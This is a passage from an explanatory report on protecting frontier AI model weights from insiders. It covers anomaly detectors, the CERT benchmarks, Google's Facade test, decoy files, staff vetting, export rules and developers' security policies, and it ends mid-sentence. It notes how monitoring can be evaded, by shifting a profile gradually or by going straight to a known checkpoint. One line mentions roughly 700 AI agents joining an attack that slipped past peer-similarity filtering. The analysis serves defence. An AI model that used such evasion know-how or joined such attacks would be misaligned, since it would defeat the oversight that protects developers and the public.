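Anomaly detection starts with a profile of normal behaviour. Suppose a researcher has opened an average of 40 files a day over the past 60 days, with a standard deviation of 12 (a measure of how much the daily number varies). Today she opens 100. Her score is

(100 − 40) / 12 = 5 standard deviations,

which is very unusual for her.

The detector then compares her with her peers. If her team is preparing a release and its members open an average of 85 files each today, with a standard deviation of 20, she is less than one standard deviation above their average. If they average 42 with a standard deviation of 13, she is 4.5 standard deviations above it, and her activity is harder to explain. A real detector does this for many measures, such as working hours, servers contacted and data sent, and combines them into one score per person per day.

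Someone must then choose the threshold for an alert. If a company has 2,000 employees and its analysts can examine ten alerts a day, it can flag 0.5 per cent of its staff each day. For each alert, an analyst looks up what the flagged employee was working on, perhaps asks a manager, and then closes the alert or opens an investigation.

A patient insider can shift her profile gradually. If she opens 5 per cent more files each week, she doubles her normal level in about 14 weeks without a sudden jump. Comparing her with her peers makes this harder, but the comparison works poorly for a team of three or for the only person who does a particular job.

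### Carnegie Mellon's invented company

Testing a detector requires logs in which the malicious events are labelled. Companies rarely share such logs, because they contain private information about staff and details of the company's defences. The CERT division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, working with the company ExactData, therefore generated artificial logs for a US military research programme. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes the method.

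Their program simulates the computer activity of a large organisation over 500 days. Each simulated employee has colleagues, friends, interests, a personality and a level of job satisfaction, and these affect one another. For example, layoffs in a team reduce its remaining members' satisfaction, and unhappy employees become less punctual. The program then generates logs of the resulting logins, website visits, emails, file activity and removable drive use.

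Glasser and Lindauer added a few malicious employees, based on scenarios they developed with counter-intelligence experts. In one, an employee who survives a round of layoffs uploads documents to Dropbox for personal gain. In another, a systems administrator steals his supervisor's password with a program that records keystrokes, then sends an alarming email to the whole company.

| Version | Employees | Planted insiders | Employees per insider |
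|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1,000 | 70 | 14 |
| 5.2 | 2,000 | 99 | 20 |
| 6.2 | 4,000 | 5 | 800 |

*Insight-LLM* (2025) counts 7,316 malicious events among the 32.8 million in version 4.2, or about one in 4,500. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.98 per cent of events. Accuracy is almost meaningless here, so researchers usually report precision (the share of alerts that are genuine), recall (the share of malicious events that the detector finds) or F1, a kind of average of the two.

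Scores also depend on which version of the CERT dataset a study uses. Jurišić and Tomičić (2026), in *The Cert Dataset Decade*, reviewed 131 studies and found that nearly half used version 4.2, while fewer than a quarter used version 6.2, where insiders are much rarer. They call the resulting scores a "performance bubble".

### Recent scores

*RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites a result from before language models, in which a combination of four anomaly detectors found 60 per cent of malicious insiders when analysts could investigate only 0.1 per cent of the data. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports that fixed thresholds produced about 80 false alarms a day on version 4.2 of the CERT dataset, which covers a company of 1,000 people. Combining evidence from behaviour, emails and the order of events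 still left 6.3 a day. The paper also wrongly describes CERT as a real company's data.

Language models can read log entries as text without training on examples of attacks. In Li and colleagues' system, several models vote on whether an entry is malicious, and models with better past scores get more weight. The system matched or beat earlier methods on versions 4.2 and 5.2 of the CERT insider threat dataset. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, also uses the system, and Li and colleagues say it has cut manual log review there by about 90 per cent. That figure measures saved work and doesn't show how many real incidents the system misses.

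Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026), in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, put each employee's events in order and divide them into overlapping windows of ten. One model describes each window with 17 risk indicators, and another looks at a series of these descriptions and decides which windows are malicious. On version 5.2, this method's F1 was 11.4 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier language-model system, which found every attack but raised too many false alarms. The experiment used small open models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest current models could do.

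### Why the scores are probably too high

Alghamdi and colleagues had 3.4 million windows from the 99 malicious employees alone, too many to run through the models. They selected 9,571, taking each person's largest burst of malicious activity and some harmless windows around it, so 46 per cent of the test windows were malicious. The share in the full dataset is at most 0.13 per cent, because each of the roughly 10,300 malicious events falls into no more than ten windows. A detector that catches 90 per cent of malicious windows and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones would have a precision of 94 per cent on the sample but only about 2 per cent on the full data. They acknowledge that their precision does not reflect the real proportion of attacks. The comparison between systems is fairer, since all of them were tested on the same sample.

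Information from the test can also leak into the detector. Li and colleagues set their models' voting weights using scores from the test set, so their results don't show how well the system would work on unfamiliar data. *ADSAGE* (2020) describes an earlier detector with a nearly perfect score. That detector used a small part of the data and took account of whether an employee would later quit, which no employer can know in advance. *DMFI* (2025) avoids one form of leakage by testing on different employees from those used for training. But the 70 insiders follow a handful of scripts, so a detector can still learn a script from one employee and recognise it in another.

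Studies also divide the data differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM with Explicit and Implicit Graph* (2025) tested ten randomly chosen employees from version 5.2 and what it calls all 29 insiders from version 6.2, although Jurišić and Tomičić count only five in that version.

The artificial behaviour may be the largest problem. Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real data, so they mostly had to guess how often employees do things. Their logs were also cleaner than the real ones that the research programme later used. They argue that researchers can use such data to test whether a detector finds a specified pattern, such as heavy use of USB drives, but not whether people with this pattern are more likely to be malicious. Most later studies have used the data to make broader claims.

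Newer test sets support the suspicion that CERT is too easy. Chimera uses language-model agents to simulate a company and 15 kinds of insider attack. Existing detectors scored an average F1 of 0.83 on its logs, compared with 0.99 on CERT, according to its project page, *Dataset and Source Code*. Help Net Security's *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat* (2025) reports that experts rated Chimera's logs almost as realistic as a rare set from real people. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) adds records from central login systems, which matter greatly in a cluster and are missing from CERT. However, about one in 28 of its 2,904 records is relevant to an attack, still a far higher share than an analyst would see in practice.

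### Rare insiders and false alarms

Even a detector that performs as well in a real company as it did in the laboratory may produce mostly false alarms. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed why. Let *p* be the share of days on which someone does something malicious, *d* the chance that the detector flags such a day, and *f* the chance that it flags a harmless one. The share of alerts that are genuine is

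*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If *p* is tiny, the harmless days dominate the result unless *f* is tiny too. A company with 2,000 employees has about 500,000 person-days of work a year. Suppose 20 of those days are malicious and the detector catches 90 per cent of them.

| False-alarm rate | Genuine alerts | False alerts | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | about 5,000 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 18 | about 500 | 3.5% |
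| 0.01% | 18 | about 50 | 26% |

At the 1 per cent rate, the company gets about 20 alerts each working day. If each takes half an hour to check, the company needs slightly more than one full-time analyst, which any frontier developer can afford. But only one alert in 279 would be genuine, and an analyst who has closed hundreds of false alerts may close the genuine one too.

Axelsson cites studies of power stations and factories which suggest that operators stop trusting an alarm when half of its warnings are false. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent is too high for this company by that standard, but the standard seems too strict here. Those operators have to react at once, while a security team could spend a whole day on each of 68 alerts a year. At a larger company, the number of alerts soon becomes unmanageable.

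Repeated misconduct improves the odds. Suppose the 20 malicious days belong to two insiders who act on ten days each, and the detector catches only 30 per cent of such days. If the days are independent, the chance that it flags a given insider at least once is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

A developer can therefore accept a lower detection rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, as long as it expects insiders to act slowly. This doesn't work against someone who copies the weights in a single evening, because the detector has only one chance to catch them.

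### Google's test with volunteers

The best field evidence comes from Google, which has used the Facade detector since 2018. Facade scores each access to a document, database table or internal website by how well the person fits the resource (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, *Facade*, 2024). It describes a person mainly by the colleagues they meet, report to or review code with, and a resource by the people who have used it before.

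In theory, a perfectly trained version of Facade would rank accesses by lift, which is a resource's share of a group's accesses divided by its share of the whole company's. Suppose a folder of chip designs accounts for 0.1 per cent of all accesses but 5 per cent of the chip team's. The lift is 50, so an access by a team member looks normal. If the folder accounts for only 0.001 per cent of the sales team's accesses, the lift is 0.01, and an access by a salesperson looks suspicious. Google trains Facade without any examples of attacks, by teaching it to tell real accesses from artificial ones that pair one employee's access with another employee's profile.

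For the test, fifteen Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their own work. Some of them targeted AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. They used their normal access and chose their own methods, but Google did not allow them to take anything out. Investigators later identified 980 events that belonged to the simulated attacks. Google records about 10 billion events a year after removing repeats.

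Checking individual events took too much work. Analysts who examined the most suspicious one in 100,000 would have had to read about 270 a day and would have found four of the 980. Facade did better when it ranked people by their activity over the past week and left out anyone analysts had checked in the previous seven days. By investigating ten people a day, analysts would have found three or four of the fifteen attackers.

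That is 140 investigations over two weeks, or about 40 for each attacker found. If the company had contained one attacker instead of fifteen, analysts would have needed about 600 investigations for each success. Because the sample is small, finding three of fifteen attackers is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 4 to 48 per cent.

The test suited Facade because the volunteers had to look outside their normal work, which is the behaviour it detects best. Kantchelian and colleagues also assume that an analyst who investigates an attacker will recognise the attack. But real thieves would also have to get the data out, which would give Google's other defences another chance to catch them.

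Facade's main weakness is in detecting employees who misuse files that are part of their job. Kantchelian and colleagues say it is unsuitable for this and that Google relies on other defences. Ding's theft, which began about four years after Google started using Facade, fits this description.

Field studies like this are rare, and even this one used volunteers. An earlier Carnegie Mellon project, *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data* by Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, inserted fictional attacks into records of real employees' activity, so only the harmless activity was real. Kantchelian and colleagues report that Facade found several real, previously unsuspected malicious events in its first weeks, but they don't say how many it missed. No company can measure that directly, since it knows only about the insiders it has caught. Published experiments therefore give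 no reliable detection rate against real insiders.

### Why training clusters are harder, and sometimes easier

The CERT data and Google's test both concern office activity. In a training cluster, the volume of data a person reads is a poor warning sign. Lablup's cluster started about three multi-node sessions a day. If each session loads one checkpoint and sessions start at random, the number of loads per day has a standard deviation of about 1.75. A thief who reads one extra checkpoint therefore raises the day's total by 0.6 standard deviations, which a detector with a useful threshold would not flag.

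Comparing access logs with the scheduler's records works better, especially if users have to declare which checkpoints each job needs. A read that matches no job should trigger an alert even if it is small. This method still misses misuse within an approved job, such as an evaluation that also copies the model to another folder. The amount written could reveal the copying, because an evaluation normally saves a few megabytes of scores and doesn't need to write two terabytes.

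Researchers are difficult to profile because their work changes often. Someone may study training data for a month, debug a model at three in the morning before a deadline, and then join another team. Facade handles such moves fairly well because Google updates each person's list of colleagues daily. A model trained a year earlier also performed almost as well as a new one. But if 100 people on the training team all have good reasons to open the checkpoints, doing so looks normal for each of them, including one who plans to steal a copy.

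Google's method would also need changes for checkpoints. It leaves out the first access to any resource because there is no history to compare it with. Lablup's cluster wrote a new checkpoint about every two hours, and a thief might be the first person to open one. To catch that access, the detector would have to treat the whole checkpoint store as a single resource.

Automated accounts add many identities to monitor. Suppose a cluster has 200 human users and 5,000 automated accounts. If 1 per cent of each group triggers a false alert each day, there will be two false alerts for human users and 50 for automated accounts. But many automated accounts behave predictably. A tool that only stops and restarts jobs should never open an email or create an account, so a simple rule can flag either action.

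AI agents are as numerous as automated accounts and behave as irregularly as researchers. Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade doesn't work for agents, because they have no meetings or managers, and that how to describe them remains an open question. One of Facade's features could also hide an attack by agents. To reduce false alarms, Facade ignores an unusual event if several people with similar jobs did something similar at about the same time, on the assumption that an attacker will struggle to compromise many people at once. That assumption is reasonable for employees but fails for copies of one model, as the roughly 700 agents that joined OpenAI's July attack showed.

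### Fixed rules and decoy files

A fixed rule raises an alert whenever a specified event occurs, without using a profile of normal behaviour. Kantchelian and colleagues say that rules work extremely well against known behaviour, but that a company's systems and its attackers' methods change too fast for rules to cover everything. This limitation is serious across the whole of Google, but matters less for a checkpoint store, which only a few kinds of job have any reason to read. An operator can list those jobs and treat a read by anything else as an incident. Rules also suit events that should never happen, such as when an engineer approves her own request or a server stops sending logs.

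A decoy file is bait that nobody needs for their work. An operator might place a folder that appears to contain an unreleased model next to the real checkpoints and raise an alert when anyone opens it. False alarms should be rare, since training jobs load files by exact name. Backup programs and virus scanners open every file, so the alert has to exempt them, but an insider who controls one of those programs could then read the decoys unnoticed.

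Decoys are more likely to catch a thief who opens many files. Suppose an operator hides 20 decoys among 523 real checkpoints, the number Lablup counted. Someone who opens one file at random has a chance of less than 4 per cent of picking a decoy, while someone who opens 50 has a chance of about 85 per cent. A researcher who knows which checkpoint is the best will go straight to it and avoid the decoys. Decoys are most useful against stolen accounts and people exploring outside their own area, the cases Facade also detects best. To catch insiders who already know which files they want, the operator needs the rules on matching jobs and on the amount of data written.

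Narrow permissions make all of these methods work better. If 1,000 people can open the checkpoint store and 1 per cent of them trigger a false alarm each day, analysts have ten false alarms to check daily. If only 20 people can open it, analysts have one every five days and have time to investigate it properly.

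## Vetting of staff and contractors

Vetting means checking someone's background before granting access, and again while they hold it. Locks and approval rules limit what people can do but leave them the access their jobs require. Employers use vetting to judge what people are likely to do with that access, since its misuse is the hardest kind for detectors such as Google's Facade to spot. If only 20 people can open the checkpoint store, their employer can vet each of them closely.

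### The five sensitivity levels

Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Companies would review each position once a year and whenever its duties change. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians of the weights. A companion document defines the jobs at SenL-2 to SenL-4, but the obligations in the draft show roughly how the levels differ.

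| Level | Checks | Obligations added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form; new check every 18 months; periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | As SenL-1, with somewhat more frequent new checks | None beyond SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form; closer monitoring | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on outside work |
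| SenL-4 | Disclosure form; interviews with the person and with referees | Notice of travel; acknowledgement of two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | As SenL-4, with a new check every 13 months and intensive monitoring of work on protected systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the job |

Everyone fills in the same form, which the draft calls a "Private SF-86". The original SF-86 is the long questionnaire on which applicants for US security clearances list their past homes, jobs, debts, relatives and foreign contacts. The private version asks for similar information, but the company can check it only against sources private employers may lawfully use.

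More frequent checks add little at the top level. If someone's circumstances change at a random moment, the next scheduled check comes an average of nine months later at SenL-1 and six and a half months later at SenL-5. A warning sign or a promotion to a higher level would trigger an earlier check. Ding's first uploads from Google went unnoticed for 19 months, so even the slowest schedule would have required a new check in that time. That check might have covered his outside business, but he signed a false statement for Google's investigator and could also have lied on a form.

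Continuous monitoring can detect changes between checks. The US government's catalogue of security controls, on which the draft builds, cites "compelling evidence" that disgruntled behaviour or conflicts with colleagues often precede some types of insider crime. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want security staff to work with the legal and personnel departments. But most unhappy employees never harm anyone, so a manager who hears of a grievance should usually start by talking to the employee. Employees will probably stop raising grievances if they expect to lose access for doing so.

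Contractors are harder to vet than staff. The draft would assign sensitivity levels to outside hardware developers and extend security requirements to subcontractors. If several companies run a cluster together, the model developer would have to trust the others' checks or repeat them. Sometimes even a basic check would help. The Akhter brothers had pleaded guilty to computer crimes ten years before Opexus dismissed them, so either the company's check missed their convictions or someone accepted the risk.

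### The limits of private vetting

Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the closest a private company can come to a government clearance, but concede that it may be too weak against the states it is meant to stop. Government investigators can search intelligence and police records that employers cannot see. Lying to an investigator is a federal crime, whereas an employer who catches an applicant lying can usually only reject or dismiss them.

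A state can also prepare a candidate for vetting, who may have a real degree, referees who confirm every detail, and no criminal history. RAND's experts thought states had a good chance of placing someone in a job at an average technology company. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the SenL interviews would reduce that chance.

The draft does not settle whether companies need classified contracts, shared government information or new laws to vet people properly. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later working copy of the rule, describes two options. A formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides who passes would give the strongest assurance, but it might require new legal powers. Companies could also use the sensitivity levels without the government, though government information would help. The working copy is not a published edition of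 the standard, so its wording may change.

### Spies who had passed a check

Governments have vetted staff for decades, and their failures show what a background check can miss. PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security, keeps a database of American spies compiled from public sources. Using it, Herbig (2017), in *Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, compared 209 people who had committed espionage-related offences. That is about three a year over 69 years. If three million Americans held clearances at any one time, and every spy had been one of them, the rate would be

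3 ÷ 3,000,000 = 1 in a million

per person per year. The true rate is higher by an unknown amount, because the database contains only spies whom someone caught. A custodian of frontier weights is also a much more attractive target than a typical clearance holder, so an AI company should not assume that its own risk is this small.

Herbig's earlier study, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), covered 173 people. According to the Washington Times (2008), nine of the 11 most recent had held security clearances, and three of those nine had hidden parts of their past, invented identities or used false documents when they applied. A perfect check of every application might have stopped those three, but the other six would still have passed, either because they turned to spying later or because nothing in their records revealed their intentions. Edward Snowden, who was not in the study, also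 held a clearance.

Nine of the 11 had volunteered and two had been recruited, so a company that looks only for approaches by foreign agents would miss most people like them. Four had serious mental or emotional problems, and support for staff in difficulty may prevent some cases that a questionnaire would not. Herbig cautioned that 11 cases are too few to establish a trend.

Six of the 11 spies (55 per cent) had foreign relatives, close friends or business ties. Such ties would be a useful warning sign in a workforce where few people have them, but they would not help an investigator find a spy in an AI laboratory where 60 per cent of the staff have relatives abroad. The investigator would need something more specific, such as an undeclared company or regular unexplained payments.

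These studies indicate that a clean check at hiring is weak evidence of someone's loyalty five years later. They cannot show how well vetting works overall, because they cover only convicted spies and leave out would-be spies whom investigators turned away or who never applied because they feared the interview.

### Nuclear sites and disease laboratories

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan reached much the same conclusion in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), which draws lessons from failures at nuclear and other heavily guarded sites. They warn managers not to assume that background checks will solve the problem, or that colleagues will recognise and report warning signs. One of their examples is the murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by two of her bodyguards in October 1984. The killers were Sikhs, and the Indian army had stormed the holiest Sikh temple that June.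 A loyalty check a year earlier could not have taken that attack into account.

The anthrax letters of 2001 show how an employer can overlook existing warning signs. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist with authorised access to anthrax at a US Army laboratory, sent the letters, which killed five people. He died in 2008 before any trial. He had a long psychiatric history but kept his access for years after the attacks.

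The US government tightened access to dangerous germs and toxins after the 2001 anthrax letters. Officials also considered extending personnel reliability programmes, which continually assess whether staff are stable and trustworthy, to all laboratories that handle these materials. The NSABB (2009), the government's advisory board on biosecurity, warned that a national mandate could have unintended consequences for research. Continual assessment carries a similar risk at AI companies, because staff who fear losing their jobs may hide an illness or a debt that their employer could have helped with.

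At a nuclear site or disease laboratory, a careful inventory can, at least in principle, reveal that uranium or a vial has been stolen. Copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Repeated vetting is therefore more valuable to an AI company than to a site that can count its stock.

### When showing a file counts as an export

Vetting an employee from abroad also raises a legal question about what the company may show them. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as an export, even inside the United States. Lawyers call such a domestic release a deemed export. A foreign person here is anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident and does not have refugee or asylum status.

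If an Indian citizen on a work visa opens a controlled file in San Francisco, the regulations treat this as an export to India, even though the file has not left the building. Showing her the file therefore requires a licence if sending it to India would require one.

According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, each licence application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to judge whether the person might pass the technology on. The employer must keep the person away from the controlled work until officials decide. Some exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The separate rules for military technology are stricter, with a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals.

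Defence contractors and chipmakers have long used technology control plans to comply with these rules. The plans are written procedures that specify who may see controlled material and under what conditions, so they essentially apply least privilege, with a legal penalty for violations. The Commerce Department expects them to cover management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

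AI models complicate these plans because they can generate information that nobody has stored in a file. An employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help make a biological weapon might receive output that is itself controlled, and a log of opened files would not record that release. Just Security therefore recommends that laboratories log staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

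### The licence requirement of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement applied to every destination and every foreign person, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide. Its foreign employees also lost access.

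After two weeks of negotiation, the department lifted the requirement on 30 June and Anthropic began restoring access. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* puts the shutdown at 19 days. The settlement covered only these two models, and Just Security warns that the government could take similar action against any lab's future models.

The order went well beyond access to weights, covering foreign employees who could only send questions to a model as well as those who administered the checkpoint store. It also applied regardless of an employee's record, even to a researcher who had passed every check, so better vetting at Anthropic would not have satisfied it.

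The episode shows why a developer should be able to restrict a model by user and by role. A company with reliable records of its employees' status can at least keep the permitted ones working while it applies for licences for the rest. Those records must already be accurate when an order arrives, because Anthropic had no time to compile them afterwards. They are also sensitive, so only the few people who administer the restriction should be able to read them.

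### The government's offer of help

A week before the order, on 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Defense and Energy departments, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA to partner with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days. The partnerships may include help for AI companies with vetting staff, shared threat intelligence, joint security tests, and better physical and computer security at datacentres.

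The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. Agencies could meet the deadline by sharing threat intelligence alone, without vetting any AI company's staff, because the memorandum says only that the partnerships "may include" vetting. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's summary, also stresses that companies join voluntarily. The most useful help would be an answer about a named person before that person gets access to the weights, which would be worth much more than general advice on screening.

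Government help would fill the main gap that Thiergart and colleagues identify. But if officials can advise a company against giving someone access, they gain influence over whom it employs in its most important jobs. A company that depends on government contracts or export licences may find such advice hard to ignore. It should therefore agree in advance which roles the advice covers, and the person concerned should have some way to challenge it.

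### Employment and privacy law

Many frontier laboratories are headquartered in California. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer who orders a background report from an outside investigator must disclose its nature and scope, get the person's written permission and let them request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a candidate a counter-intelligence assessment.

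A candidate who receives a copy of the report could alert a suspected intelligence officer mentioned in it. But the right to a copy also protects innocent people from mistakes. Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet are often shared by thousands of people, so a database search can easily confuse two of them. A researcher who never sees the report can't point out that a business listed in it belongs to someone else.

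Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation, or that Congress exempt a few sensitive AI jobs from the state's procedures. Either would solve the company's problem but leave the candidate worse off. A fairer arrangement would add an independent reviewer who can see the full file and question the candidate about it. The delay would matter little if it applied to 20 custodians rather than every new employee.

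Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether companies can lawfully carry out the post-hiring monitoring they want in California and Illinois. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or scans of eyes and faces, which affects door controls as well as logins. Monitoring work on protected systems is easier to defend than monitoring private accounts, because the employer owns the systems and can explain exactly what it records.

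Federal law also forbids most employers to discriminate by national origin. It protects citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum from most discrimination by citizenship status in hiring. There are exceptions where a law or government contract requires particular treatment, but a general worry about China does not qualify. An employer can ask everyone in a role about foreign business ties, but asking only those with Chinese names would risk a lawsuit and miss people like the native-born volunteers in the American espionage cases.

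### Whom to keep out, and of what

Some US officials considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, according to a report by The Information cited by Just Security, but industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June. Some evidence supports such a restriction. The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil for states or companies between 1990 and 2019, and found that 59.9 per cent were foreign-born, far above the foreign-born share of the population. A foreign government can also pressure a loyal employee by threatening relatives at home.

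Secrecy News reports that 65 per cent of the spies in Herbig's 2008 study were native-born. This is compatible with the Cato Institute's figure, because Herbig counted only Americans while the Cato Institute also counted foreign nationals and commercial spies. Both figures show that a ban on foreigners would leave much of the threat in place.

Such a ban would also exclude many innocent people for every spy it stopped. The Cato Institute counted 890 foreign-born spies, or about 30 a year, in a foreign-born population that averaged more than 30 million. That is roughly one spy per million people each year. Even if the risk among foreign staff at a frontier laboratory were a thousand times higher, the laboratory would have to exclude 1,000 people to avoid one spy a year.

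A nationality ban would exclude so many researchers that they would be very hard to replace. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. It also cites a count showing that 38 per cent of authors at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. These figures overstate how many people a ban would exclude, because many of them are now citizens or permanent residents. Even so, a ban would send some of the rest to competitors, including Chinese ones, and they would take their knowledge with them.

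A proposal in Just Security would grade checks by the harm a person in each role could do. Most staff would need only a legal-status check and a search of government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous capabilities would answer questions about travel, business and continuing contacts with certain countries. The few who can move model weights or switch off safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. Under federal regulations (eCFR), the US government already grades its own posts by the damage their holders could do to national security.

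A person's vetting grade has to depend on what their account could access rather than on their job title, so a junior engineer who maintains the permission system should get the same grade as the custodians.

Government clearances would improve the checks on that small group, but they normally require US citizenship, and Thiergart has said they take too long for the AI industry. Requiring them of every researcher would exclude most non-citizens and delay everyone else. Requiring them of a few custodians is more practical, though the company would lose some of the candidates who know the systems best.

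Others would rely on technical limits, which work the same way whatever a person's passport or motives. Thiergart and colleagues make this argument for two-person approval, which they consider especially important because private vetting is limited. But technical limits and vetting also strengthen each other. In the earlier calculation, each of the 20 custodians had a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year. Suppose better vetting halves that chance.

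| | 1% risk each | 0.5% risk each |
|---|---|---|
| Any custodian can act alone | 18% | 9.5% |
| Two must agree | 1.7% | 0.45% |

If vetting halves the chance that any one custodian is compromised, it cuts the danger roughly in half when one custodian can act alone, and by almost three-quarters when two must agree, because an attacker then needs both to be compromised. This assumes that compromises are independent, and nobody has measured whether vetting really halves the risk. The result still suggests that close vetting is most valuable for the few people who can approve an operation on the weights. A researcher who can only send a model questions needs much less vetting, provided that the interface keeps the weights out of reach.

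## Company disclosures, audits and legal duties

To learn whom a developer has vetted and who can approve an operation on the model weights, outsiders depend on what the company publishes, what independent assessors find and what the law forces it to disclose. The leading American developers publish safety frameworks that describe the dangers they prepare for and the protection they promise. Most of these frameworks do not make clear whether that protection is meant to hold against the developer's own staff.

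### Five developers' promises

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 calls for safeguards that can withstand malicious actors "either internal or external", as quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. The framework lists least privilege among its controls, but OpenAI does not say which class of attacker, such as criminal groups or states, it expects to stop. The framework requires extra safeguards during development for models at its highest danger level, Critical, even if OpenAI never releases those models. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the details of those safeguards as vague or missing.

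Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) ties its security recommendations to RAND's scale. It recommends SL2 for models that could seriously help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that automate it. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, so Google could follow its recommendation for a model with dangerous knowledge of biology and still leave the weights exposed to a dishonest administrator.

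In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to restrict its most dangerous models to a small number of experts and to prevent theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI's August 2025 framework aimed to stop theft by a motivated non-state actor, a category that excludes states and does not distinguish employees from outsiders.

| Developer | Insiders in scope? | States in scope? |
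|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025 standard) | Only those without access to systems that process weights | Only broad, untargeted campaigns |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Yes, in general terms | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | From SL3, for models that accelerate AI research | Routine state operations at SL4, for models that automate AI research |
| Meta (February 2025) | Not separately; small group with access to the most dangerous models | Not specified |
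| xAI (August 2025) | Not separately | No |

Anthropic looks weak in this table partly because its wording was more precise than the other companies'. OpenAI's broad wording covers every insider but contains almost nothing an outsider could check.

### Anthropic's 2025 security standard

ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, is not the same as RAND's SL3. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had implemented the ASL-3 security standard with more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs access to the model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

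Anthropic had also introduced a preliminary limit on outbound data. It expected to lower the limit over time until even an intruder who controlled much of the system would struggle to copy out the weights unnoticed. The work had already helped the company learn which data were leaving its systems and why. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, as the SL5 draft proposes.

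About 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related tasks. Companies that hosted its models had to provide equivalent controls, including access logs and protection against their own insiders. In an earlier plan, from October 2024, Anthropic had also proposed using fake model weights as decoys and simulating attacks by insiders.

Anthropic said that outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. It also held a SOC 2 Type 2 attestation, for which an auditor tests whether a company's general security controls worked over a period of months. But the published account includes no test results for the two-person rule. Anthropic wrote that it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls but did not say how many there were. An administrator with an exception might not need a second approver.

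### The insiders it left out

On 14 May 2025, shortly before the ASL-3 standard took effect, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that the standard should stop. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. A sophisticated insider has standing access to systems that process weights or can request time-limited access, while a basic insider has no access to them. If 50 employees out of 1,000 can make that request, the standard covers the other 950. All the custodians in the earlier calculations would be outside its scope, regardless of their skill.

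Those 50 are still subject to the rules, including two-person approval. The exclusion only limits what Anthropic claims the rules achieve, so Anthropic does not promise that two-person approval will stop a dishonest administrator, even though that is its purpose.

Anthropic justified the narrow scope by arguing that ASL-3 guards against models that help individuals or small groups build weapons, so stopping most opportunistic thieves is enough. It excluded state programmes because it expected such models to add little to what states can already do. This argument is reasonable if the thief is also the person who misuses the model, but weaker if a corrupt administrator sells a copy to someone else. As critics of the change pointed out, it is also weak for models that speed up AI research, since a state might want those models most.

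### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

Anthropic runs its models in datacentres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose employees can physically reach the servers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in November 2025 that this put the company in breach of its own policy. His post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, builds the case in four steps:

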